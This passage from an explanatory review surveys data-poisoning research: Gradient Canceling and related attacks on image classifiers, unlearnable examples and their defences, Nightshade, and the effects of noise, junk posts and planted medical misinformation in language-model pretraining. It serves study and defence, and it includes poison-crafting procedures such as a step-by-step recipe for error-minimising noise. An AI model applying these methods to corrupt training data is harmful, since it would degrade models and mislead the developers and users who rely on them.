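The attack raised the error of three kinds of classifier on e-mails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The training set had 100 e-mails, and the attacker added up to 20 more. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for logistic regression and for Adaline, a linear classifier trained with squared error. A neural network with ten hidden units reached 25%. In a second test, where the classifiers had to distinguish ransomware from harmless programs, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

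Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a ten-class logistic regression on 1,000 MNIST images. Poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the classifier's error, while adding images with random wrong labels did much less harm. The errors rose across all ten digits, which is the goal of an availability attack. The same method can also target a single digit. When the attacker tried to make the classifier mistake 8s for 3s, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and barely affected the other digits.

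Muñoz-González and colleagues also tested attackers who had the training data but did not know the developer's learning algorithm, so they had to use a substitute model. Poison made for one linear classifier worked almost as well on the other and did noticeable but smaller damage to the neural network. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

The attack did little damage on a full-sized training set. Lu and colleagues ran it on MNIST with 42,000 clean training images and ε = 3%. Logistic regression lost 2.53 points of accuracy, the three-layer network 0.37 and the convolutional network 0.09. Because the attack builds its poisoned points one at a time, the run on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours, or about three months.

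### Neural networks and the leader-follower game

In 2022, Lu and colleagues modeled poisoning as a Stackelberg game, the economics term for a contest in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by adding data, and the developer follows by training on the mixture. Their algorithm alternates between improving the poison a little and training the model for 20 steps.

To predict the follower's response, the algorithm uses the curvature of the training loss, which shows how far the parameters would move before the loss settled again. It computes the curvature's effect only in the directions it needs, without building the full curvature matrix. It also creates all the poison at once by training a second neural network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, instead of adjusting each image separately. The labels are unchanged. Against the convolutional network on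 MNIST, the attack took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 hours for the back-gradient method.

At ε = 3%, it lowered accuracy on MNIST by 2.79 points for logistic regression, 1.50 for the three-layer network and 1.11 for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 4.29 points for a small convolutional network and 5.54 for ResNet-18.

ResNet-18 made few mistakes before the attack, so its modest drop in accuracy roughly doubled its error rate, from 5.1% to 10.6%. The drop was about 35 times as large as that from simple label flips at the same budget. Lu and colleagues were still disappointed, because attacks on simpler problems can reduce accuracy by much more than the share of poison. Accuracy fell only slowly as the budget grew, and ResNet-18 lost 17.2 points when there was as much poison as clean data.

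The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the model and the training procedure. Lu and colleagues also built poison against substitute models and found a different pattern from the one Muñoz-González and colleagues had reported. Poison built against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points and of the three-layer network by 1.47, about as much as poison built for each model directly. Poison built against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. The earlier study's substitute network had only ten hidden units and its training sets were tiny, which may explain the difference. Under either pattern, an attacker who picks the wrong substitute loses most of the effect.

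### Which models poisoned data can produce

In 2023, Lu and colleagues first chose a set of bad parameters, *w*, and then asked whether any poisoned data could make training produce it.

The answer depends on gradients. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss on an example changes as each parameter changes, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let μ be the clean training data and ν the poison, and let *g*(μ) and *g*(ν) be their average gradients at the target *w*. Training can come to rest at *w* only if the two cancel:

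*g*(μ) + ε *g*(ν) = 0

The regression example satisfies this condition. The gradient of the squared loss on one point is (*wx* − *y*)*x*, up to a constant factor. At the target slope of 0, this is −1 for each clean point and 100 for the poisoned point. With ε = 0.01, the sum is −1 + 0.01 × 100 = 0.

#### Least squares has no threshold

If *x* and *y* can take any value, the attacker can give the poison a gradient of any size and direction, and so can reach every target at any ε above zero. This remains true when training penalises large parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that gradient-based attacks had already been used before 2017 against ridge regression and LASSO, which both use such penalties.

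Lu and colleagues tested the result on artificial two-dimensional data, and their attack reached the same target line with every budget they tried. With a smaller budget, the poisoned points had to lie further from the clean ones, which would make them easier to notice. Limiting the range of the data brings back a threshold. In the regression example, if *x* and *y* must both stay between −1 and 1, the largest gradient a poisoned point can have at slope 0 is 1. The attacker then needs one poisoned point for every clean one, or ε = 100%.

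#### Logistic regression has one

Logistic regression turns the score *w*·*x* into a probability. For a label *y* of +1 or −1, its loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−*t*)), where *t* = *y*(*w*·*x*) is positive when the model classifies the example correctly.

The threshold comes from the inner product ⟨*w*, *g*⟩, which multiplies each parameter by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results. When ⟨*w*, *g*⟩ is positive, training shrinks the parameters and makes the model less confident. When it is negative, training makes the parameters larger. For a single example,

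⟨*w*, *g*⟩ = −*t* / (1 + e*ᵗ*)

An example that the target model misclassifies has a negative *t*, so it always pushes the parameters to shrink. A correctly classified example pushes them to grow, but this push fades at high confidence. The expression therefore has a minimum of about −0.28, near *t* = 1.28.

A bad target model usually misclassifies many clean examples, so the clean data push its parameters to shrink and ⟨*w*, *g*(μ)⟩ is positive. The poison must push back equally hard, and each poisoned example can contribute at most 0.28. This gives the condition

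ε ≥ ⟨*w*, *g*(μ)⟩ / 0.28

If ⟨*w*, *g*(μ)⟩ is 0.14, for example, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones, no matter how they place the poison. If the inner product is zero or negative, suitable poison can produce the target at any budget above zero.

On a small artificial dataset, Lu and colleagues chose targets that misclassified every example. Their attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to 0% when the budget reached the predicted threshold, but not when the budget was smaller.

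### What Gradient Canceling achieved

The attack, called Gradient Canceling, adjusts the inputs of the poisoned examples until their gradients offset those of the clean data as closely as possible. The target parameters stay fixed, so the attacker does not have to retrain the model after each adjustment. Lu and colleagues created their targets by directly altering the parameters of a cleanly trained model, which an outside attacker could not do to the real system. They then tried to reproduce the altered model through training data alone.

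The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points after retraining from scratch. TinyImageNet contains 100,000 small training photographs, and ResNet-34 is a larger version of ResNet-18.

| Model and data | Attack from 2022, ε = 3% | Gradient Canceling, ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | Drop in the target model | Estimated threshold for ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 70.87 | 115% |
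| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 20.03 | 248% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 | 108% |

The weak results of 2022 were thus partly due to the attack used, not just the networks' robustness. With the same 3% budget, Gradient Canceling increased ResNet-18's error rate from 5% to almost 19%. Letting the attacker replace clean MNIST examples instead of adding to them made little difference: at that budget, logistic regression's accuracy fell by 23.1 points instead of 23.0.

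The MNIST results depend heavily on unnatural images, however. Gradient Canceling gave some pixels values outside the range found in the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the images to that range, the drops at ε = 3% shrank to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the convolutional network. An attacker who has to submit ordinary image files would cause drops closer to these, which are still two to five times those of the 2022 attack.

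### What the threshold leaves out

A developer can use the threshold to determine when a particular set of parameters is out of reach, but not how much accuracy is safe. An attacker can do a great deal of damage without fully producing the target model. Logistic regression lost 23 points of accuracy at a budget of 3%, even though reaching the target exactly would have taken an estimated 115%.

Two models that make identical predictions can also have different thresholds. Halving all the parameters of a logistic regression makes it less confident but leaves every predicted class unchanged. When Lu and colleagues halved the parameters of their MNIST target, its estimated threshold fell from 115% to 54% and the accuracy drop at ε = 3% rose from 23 to 44 points, so the first target had been a poor choice for the attacker.

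For more than two classes and for neural networks, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues calculated the thresholds in the table with the two-class formula because it predicted the results better than the formula they proved for ten classes. The proven formula gives values about four times smaller, so the guaranteed minimum for the logistic regression target is closer to 29%. A neural network can also have many sets of parameters at which the gradients cancel, and training may settle at a different one from the attacker's target.

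The theory favours the attacker because it assumes that the attacker may use any input, and limits on the data can only make a target harder to reach. The experiments also favour the attacker because they provide the clean training data and the exact model, which Gradient Canceling needs.

### Poisoning a classifier built on a pretrained network

Many developers now build image models by taking a pretrained feature extractor, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers, and training only a linear classifier on top of it. If the extractor comes from a trusted source and stays fixed, poison in the developer's own data can affect only the classifier.

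In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this arrangement protects the developer. They used extractors trained without labels and assumed that the attacker knew the extractor's parameters. The developer trained the classifier either on the same images used to train the extractor or, in a setting called transfer learning, on a different dataset.

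With ε = 3% and no restriction on the poisoned images, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 29.5 points in the first setting and 39.4 in the second. Both drops are larger than any in the table above for Gradient Canceling at the same ε. Because the extractor is fixed, the developer trains only a linear classifier, and the 2023 experiments had already shown how vulnerable such a classifier can be. The theory also applies, with the extracted features in place of the raw inputs.

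The poisoned images had no recognisable content, and their pixel values were far larger than those of real photographs, so a basic check would catch them. When Lu and colleagues required the poison to resemble clean images, the drops shrank to 2.5 and 4.4 points. Under this requirement, the attacker can use only sets of features that come from a plausible picture.

Disguised attacks can cause larger drops than these. Part of the difficulty is meeting all the requirements in a single optimisation, so Lu and colleagues split the task into three stages. They first chose a bad linear classifier, then computed the features that would lead training towards it, then searched for natural-looking images with roughly those features. This did more damage than the restricted version of Gradient Canceling, and transfer learning was again generally the more vulnerable setting.

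## Small perturbations added to every training image

Gradient Canceling lost most of its effect when its added images had to look natural. Unlearnable examples, however, can ruin an image classifier with changes too small to notice, because the data's owner alters every image before a developer collects them. The labels stay correct. For instance, a social media company might perturb its users' photographs so that other companies cannot usefully train on them. In this case, the attacker owns the data, and the victim is a developer who took it without permission.

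### What the owner can change

A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. In experiments, the owner can usually change each number by at most 8, and researchers treat changes this small as invisible to people. Papers write this limit as ε = 8/255, which is separate from the poisoning budget. The owner can add one pattern to all images of a class or compute a separate pattern for each image.

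Random changes of this size lower a model's accuracy only slightly, so the owner has to choose the changes deliberately. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) added random noise to every CIFAR-10 training image, and a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.6% to 90.5%.

### Noise that makes the loss as small as possible

In *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), Huang, Ma and colleagues made images useless for training by lowering their loss in advance, since examples with a small loss barely change a network. If a slight change to the pixels of a cat photograph raises the network's probability of "cat" from 0.5 to 0.99, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, and the network learns little from the photograph.

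The owner does not know which network the developer will train, so they use a substitute and solve

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ the noise, and θ the parameters of the substitute network *f*. No entry of δ may exceed 8/255 in either direction. Both minimisations lower the same loss, unlike those in the usual two-level problem, where attacker and developer have opposing goals. The procedure has four steps:

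1. Train the substitute briefly on the images with their current noise.
2. For each image, compute how the loss depends on every pixel value, and move each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1. Stop when the substitute makes few enough errors on the noisy images.

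On CIFAR-10, a separate noise pattern for each image reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.8% to 19.9%, and one pattern per class reduced it to 16.4%. The data owner's substitute model was also a ResNet-18, but the per-image noise also reduced the accuracy of other networks, to 20.3% for DenseNet-121 and 29.0% for VGG-11. On 100 classes of ImageNet, one pattern per class reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 76.5% to 2.7%.

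### Noise that makes the loss as large as possible

Fowl and colleagues instead changed each image to raise the loss of a network already trained on clean images, while keeping the correct label. This produces adversarial examples, which attackers normally use to fool a trained model. The substitute network stays fixed, so the owner only has to optimise the changes to the images. In a class-targeted version, the owner changes all images of one class so that the substitute assigns them to another, for example classifying every dog as a cat.

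This noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 6.3%, worse than random guessing. On the full ImageNet dataset, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 36.6% with the basic version and to 1.5% with the class-targeted version. Even with perturbations limited to 4/255, the class-targeted noise reduced accuracy to 3.6%.

Huang and colleagues had found that error-maximising noise computed separately for each image did not stop a network from learning. They used 20 optimisation steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) points to this difference to explain the two groups' differing results.

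A developer's network trained on the altered dog images learns to connect cat-like features with the label "dog", so it classifies clean images of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that their poisoned networks confused exactly the classes that the noise had linked. When they gave each altered image the label that the substitute had assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. Class-targeted noise therefore affects the network like label errors that all favour one wrong class, although a person checking the data would find every label correct.

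### The shortcut explanation

Error-minimising and error-maximising methods have opposite objectives, but both produce noise that is very easy to classify. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, giving each piece of noise its image's label. The classifier fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise, 100% of the class-targeted error-maximising noise and 91.5% of the basic error-maximising noise. A linear classifier trained on the clean images fitted only 49.9% of them.

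The added noise gives the network a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the training labels but is missing from real test images. Shortcuts also arise by accident, as when a model learns to recognise cows by the grass around them.

A rough calculation shows how an invisible pattern can affect a detector more than the photograph it is added to. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose the owner adds the same random pattern of +8s and −8s to every cat. A linear detector can add up the values where the pattern is positive and subtract those where it is negative. The pattern contributes 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 to this total. The photograph's own values mostly cancel out, contributing about 60 × √3,072, or 3,300, if they typically lie 60 away from mid-grey.

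Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested random patterns of this kind, one per class. ResNet-18 finished at 10.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, but it learned useful features in the first epochs, before it began to rely on the pattern. Huang and colleagues likewise found that early stopping defeats random class patterns, but not their error-minimising noise.

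To test whether an easy shortcut is enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without optimisation. They drew random points clustered around a different centre for each class, turned each coordinate into a square patch of pixels, and scaled the result down. This synthetic noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%. It took less than three seconds to generate, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. Noise without the patches failed because the random cropping and flipping that developers routinely apply to training images destroyed its finer patterns.

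Shortcuts can also be nonlinear. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues examined autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule computes each pixel's value from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of this noise, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images scored 13.8%. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the noise by class. The shortcut explanation still holds if the pattern only has to be simple for the developer's network, rather than for a linear model.

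### What happens when some images are clean

Developers rarely depend on a single owner for all their images. Huang and colleagues perturbed different shares of CIFAR-10, using a separate pattern for each image, and compared training on everything with training on the clean images alone:

| Perturbed share λ | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
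| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

When one image in five is left clean, the accuracy drop shrinks from 75 points to 8. The shortcut does not help the network classify the clean images, so the loss on them stays high until the network learns real features. This attack is far weaker than Gradient Canceling, which did more harm to a ResNet-18 with a poisoning budget of only 3%, although without disguising the poison.

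Owners who only want to protect their own images succeed if the developer gains nothing by including them, and the last two columns show only a small gain. Fowl and colleagues found a slight loss in some cases. With half of ImageNet perturbed, training on everything gave 61.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for training on the clean half alone.

Owners can also protect a whole class. When Yu and colleagues perturbed one CIFAR-10 class with error-minimising noise, the trained ResNet-18 recognised 2.4% of that class's clean test images and 94.6% of those from other classes. Huang and colleagues perturbed all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset with 10,575 identities. The trained system identified those 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. Class-targeted error-maximising noise reduced the rate for those 50 people to 8%.

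The protection was weaker against face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. The system learned to compare faces from photographs of the thousands of unprotected people, and could then compare the faces of protected people too. Huang and colleagues prevented this only by perturbing the whole dataset.

### Adversarial training and other countermeasures

Adversarial training was designed to protect models from adversarial examples. At each training step, the developer finds the small change to each image that most increases the model's loss, then trains on the changed image. The network learns to give the same answer anywhere within the chosen distance of a training image. If that distance is 8/255, the range around a perturbed image includes the owner's clean original.

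The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, including a cheaper countermeasure of their own.

| Noise in the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising, per image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-minimising, per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Error-maximising | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
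| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| Synthetic, from Yu and colleagues | 25.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| One altered pixel per class | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |
| One altered pixel plus error-minimising | 20.1% | 12.2% | 39.4% |

Adversarial training brings accuracy back to within about three percentage points of what it achieves on clean images, except where the owner changes a single pixel by more than the limit. Its main drawbacks are that it needs much more computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

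In orthogonal projection, the developer first trains a linear classifier on the noisy images. The ten sets of weights it learns, one per class, show which pixel patterns best predict the labels. The developer then removes those patterns from every image and trains the real network on what remains. This works well against class patterns, including the single altered pixel, but fails against noise that the linear classifier cannot isolate.

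Compressing the images is a simpler defence. JPEG discards much of an image's fine detail, including some of the noise. Greyscale conversion removes any pattern made only of colour differences. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reports that all 12 leading attacks it covers are vulnerable to simple compression. Milder processing often fails. Against class-targeted error-maximising noise, Fowl and colleagues reached an accuracy of only 11.9% by blurring the images and 15.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

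A developer can also purify the images with a generative model. One approach adds random noise to each image, then reconstructs a clean-looking version with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove such noise. This may remove the owner's pattern. The developer needs a suitable generative model, which is easier to obtain for everyday photographs than for specialised images.

### The objection that published images cannot change

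Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2022 that data poisoning would not protect people from facial recognition. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues summarise the argument, an owner cannot alter an image after others have copied it, so its noise must withstand every method developers invent later. A company can store the photographs and wait for a better countermeasure. Users who trust the noise may also publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

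The history of robust error-minimising noise supports this objection. Ordinary error-minimising noise lowers an image's loss, but adversarial training gets past it by making a further small change that raises the loss again. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) therefore introduced noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such change. A year later, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adjusted the settings of adversarial training and reached 87.1% accuracy when training on images with this noise.

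A network with low test accuracy may still have learned useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on noisy images and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. The network trained on error-maximising noise reached 70.0%, compared with 39.6% for error-minimising noise and 36.0% for a network with random parameters, so it had learned usable features from supposedly protected photographs. This matters to an owner who wants networks to learn nothing from the photographs. A developer with 5,000 clean images would gain little from the method, since Fowl and colleagues reached 82.3% by training on that many clean images alone.

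Those who develop the noise reply that it can be useful without being unbreakable, because adversarial training takes a lot of computation and produces a worse model. Some also seek guarantees that would hold against future methods. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes work that derives certified upper limits on the test accuracy of models trained on protected data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) acknowledges that owners cannot change images they have already published, and reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the original images. Part of that gap comes from adversarial training itself, which lowered accuracy by 7 points on clean CIFAR-10 images in the table above.

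### Who leads in 2025 and 2026

Developers still have the advantage on CIFAR-10 if they can run strong adversarial training. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) finds that noise designed to survive adversarial training works only when the developer trains against changes less than half as large as the owner's. Another type of noise works only when the developer trains against large changes, so it fails against ordinary training. The same paper introduces a new noise and reports that it gives the lowest test accuracy under most of the defences covered, including two generative purifiers. Owners therefore have the advantage against many of the countermeasures that take less compute, at least according to the people who designed the noise.

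JPEG compression remains a strong defence. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) ranks it above adversarial training and three kinds of image augmentation. The ranking uses the paper's own measure of unlearnability, not test accuracy, and excludes error-maximising noise, against which the defences did not have the same effect.

Most of these tests use a small network trained from scratch, but many developers now start from a pretrained one. A pretrained network already has useful features and may depend less on a shortcut. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) addresses this weakness. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large models that process both images and text may also resist the existing noise, because of their size and extensive training. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) describes an early attempt to stop developers from fine-tuning such models on protected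 data.

### Nightshade and image generators

Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, applies small perturbations to images that developers might use to train text-to-image generators. It attacks one concept at a time. For example, an artist can alter pictures captioned "dog" so that a generator trained on them draws cats when a user asks for a dog. The altered pictures only have to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs, not the whole training set, so Nightshade avoids the main limit of unlearnable examples. Damage to one concept is closer to targeted poisoning than to an availability attack, but Nightshade's developers claim that poisoning many concepts at once degrades the generator's images in general.

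Compression may weaken such perturbations too. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines related poisons, which interfere when someone teaches an image generator a new object from a few photographs. Strong JPEG compression turned the carefully chosen noise of every poison in the study into something close to random error. Nightshade targets a different kind of training, so this result does not show that compression would defeat it.

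## Noise and errors in the text that language models are pretrained on

Language models learn mostly from text on the open web, where anyone can publish nonsense or falsehoods. Random gibberish does little harm. Even when it made up a fifth of the training text, a small model's loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Wrong or poor text can do more damage when it appears in the same contexts as good text, because the model then splits its probability between the two.

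### Pretraining and next-token loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. A program splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, a language model uses the preceding tokens, called the context, to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that follows, averaged over all positions.

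For example, the context might be "The capital of France is" and the next token "Paris". A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. GPT-2's loss on ordinary web text is about 2.9, which corresponds to a typical probability of 5.5% for the correct token.

Pretraining is a form of classification in which the context is the input and the next token is the label. Both come from the text, so someone who publishes a web page controls the inputs and the labels taken from it. The effect of bad text depends heavily on whether its contexts also occur in good text.

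### Adding random tokens

Crawlers collect gibberish from neglected websites and produce more of it when they decode a page incorrectly. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, imitated this by adding random token sequences to OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens of web pages. Every token in the vocabulary was equally likely to appear in these sequences, except for about 100 that they made more frequent, as in real gibberish. The share of random text, λ, was 1%, 5% or 20%. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on each mixture and measured its loss on clean text.

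The loss rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and 1% with 20% noise. A 1% rise from 2.9 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 5.5% to 5.3%. Some of this rise comes from a lack of clean text, since a model trained on 20% noise gets a fifth fewer real tokens in the same number of steps. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text. The result was similar for a larger GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, whose loss after 100,000 steps was 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

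### Why gibberish barely affects real predictions

A random token sequence almost never matches a passage of real text beyond its first few tokens. If no context occurs in both the clean text and the noise, the loss on the mixture splits into two separate parts:

*L*(mixture) = (1 − λ) *L*(clean) + λ *L*(noise)

A large enough model could minimise both parts of the loss at once, because each prediction counts towards only one of them. Mislabelled photographs are different because similar pictures of cats end up with conflicting labels.

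A real model has a limited number of parameters, so fitting the noise might still make its real predictions worse. Ru and colleagues worked out when this trade would lower the total loss. Let *p*₁ be the typical probability the model gives to the correct token in clean text, and *p*₂ the same for noise. Suppose the model can raise *p*₂ by one unit only if *p*₁ falls by *k* units. The trade lowers the total loss only if

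λ > *kp*₂ / (*p*₁ + *kp*₂)

Random tokens have no pattern to learn apart from their frequencies, so even large changes to the model barely raise *p*₂, and *k* is large. In a made-up example with *p*₁ = 0.055, *p*₂ = 0.00001 and *k* = 1,000, the threshold is 15%. With 5% noise, fitting the noise would raise the total loss, while with 20% it would lower the loss until *p*₁ had fallen to about 0.052.

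This result describes the best possible parameters, which training may not find, and *k* still has to be estimated from trained models. Ru and colleagues therefore tested the explanation with noise that was easier to predict. They drew token numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so that nearly all the noise came from about 3,000 of the 50,257 tokens. Easier noise has a higher *p*₂ and should do less damage to clean predictions. At λ = 5%, the model trained on Gaussian noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained on evenly spread noise.

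The same reasoning may help explain why one model can learn several languages. French text does little to help a model predict English, but it rarely interferes with those predictions because its contexts are different.

### Effects on later tasks

Ru and colleagues warn that random noise may still harm a model's performance on later tasks and cite a 1.5% fall in accuracy, but their detailed results show this fall for only one kind of noise. They kept each pretrained model fixed and trained a small classifier on its internal features for four tasks involving film reviews, product reviews and newsgroup posts. The table gives the average accuracy.

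| Noise in the pretraining text | Linear classifier | Two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1%, evenly spread | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5%, evenly spread | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20%, evenly spread | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5%, Gaussian | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Evenly spread noise had almost no effect, even at 20%. Gaussian noise lowered the score by 1.4 points with a linear classifier but did not lower it with a two-layer one, so the useful information was still in the model's features but was harder to extract. More than half of the drop came from a single task, grading film reviews on a five-step scale. Each result also comes from only one pretrained model, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

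The Gaussian model had a lower loss than the model trained on 5% evenly spread noise but did worse with the linear classifier. This illustrates why loss is a poor guide to task performance. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, models trained with evenly spread noise had a slightly lower loss than the clean model. Ru and colleagues suggest that a little noise may make a model more robust.

### Wrong tokens after real contexts

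Random tokens do much more damage when they follow real text. Peng and Jin also trained GPT-2 on OpenWebText, but left the contexts intact and replaced some of the tokens the model had to predict. This is close to symmetric label noise with 50,257 classes. When 23% of the target tokens were random and the amount of training stayed fixed, the loss on clean text rose by about 10%, from 2.87 to 3.16. That is roughly ten times the rise Ru and colleagues found with 20% random sequences.

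The loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59 when half the tokens were random and the model received twice as much training to keep the number of correct examples constant. Peng and Jin call this increase modest and describe language models as remarkably resilient.

A model that accurately learns training data with this symmetric noise halves the probability of every real continuation and spreads the other half over the whole vocabulary. Halving a probability adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, and the measured increase was 0.72. Lower confidence can therefore account for nearly all of the increase, without any change in the order of the likely tokens.

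A program that always picks the most probable token would then write much the same text as before. But chatbots commonly draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so about half of this model's tokens would be random and the output would be unreadable. The training loss supports this reading. In the fixed-training version with half the tokens random, the loss on the noisy data was 7.60, close to the 7.59 or so expected from a model that had learned the noise in this way.

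Heavy noise also made training unstable. Training failed to converge at the normal batch size when the data had one wrong token for every two correct ones (λ = 33%) or equal numbers of each (λ = 50%). Peng and Jin had to double the batch size at 33% noise and increase it twelvefold at 50%.

As with image classifiers, larger batches help because more of the random errors cancel out. In a small test with half the examples corrupted, increasing the batch size from four to eight raised the ratio of correct signal to noise from 3.0 to 3.8. A developer who did not expect so much noise could lose an expensive training run, but would notice the failure.

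### Errors that resemble real text

Random errors are spread over thousands of tokens, so each wrong token stays rare, but readable errors can repeat the same wrong answer. Peng and Jin measured the difference with image classifiers. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, accuracy was 85.4% when the errors were random and 40.7% when all the mislabelled images in a class were given the same wrong label.

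Peng and Jin also tested flawed text in translation and summarisation, using models trained from scratch. They stopped training another model early and used it to generate poor translations and summaries of real source texts. When these replaced half of the correct ones, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. They attribute the smaller rise in summarisation to its longer source texts, which give the model more information. However, the two tasks also differ in other ways, and the absolute increases are closer, at 0.80 for translation and 0.61 for summarisation.

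The effect of false text about a fact depends on its share of the text about that fact. Suppose 200 pages in a huge collection state the correct dose of a drug, and an attacker adds 300 similar pages with a wrong dose. The false pages are a negligible share of the collection but 60% of the pages that state the dose. To make the model worse in general, the attacker would have to do the same for a great many facts.

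In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile, a public text collection, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched models trained on the unaltered text on common medical benchmarks. The harm went beyond a single planted answer but was not a general loss of ability.

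### Low-quality posts from social media

Text can also be low-quality without being false. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter/X.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. For the second definition, another language model sorted posts by quality, treating sensational claims and clickbait as junk. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

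Each model trained on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, then on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. The table shows how the scores of Meta's Llama 3 8B changed with the share of junk in the posts. In the science test, the model writes out its reasoning before answering school-level questions. In the long-text test, it must find and combine information in a long document.

| Junk share of the posts | Science, popular junk | Long text, popular junk | Science, sensational junk | Long text, sensational junk |
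|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Without any added posts, the model scored 77.2 on science and 93.9 on long texts. Both kinds of junk had little or no effect at a share of 20%. Popular junk did more damage as its share rose, while sensational junk clearly lowered these two scores only when the mixture contained no better posts.

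Even the comparison posts for popular junk lowered the science score by five points, so part of the damage came from training on tweets at all. Popularity also had an effect separate from length. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, junk lowered the science score by 16.6 points relative to the comparison posts. When they selected by length alone, the difference was 10.0 points. For long texts, length mattered more than popularity.

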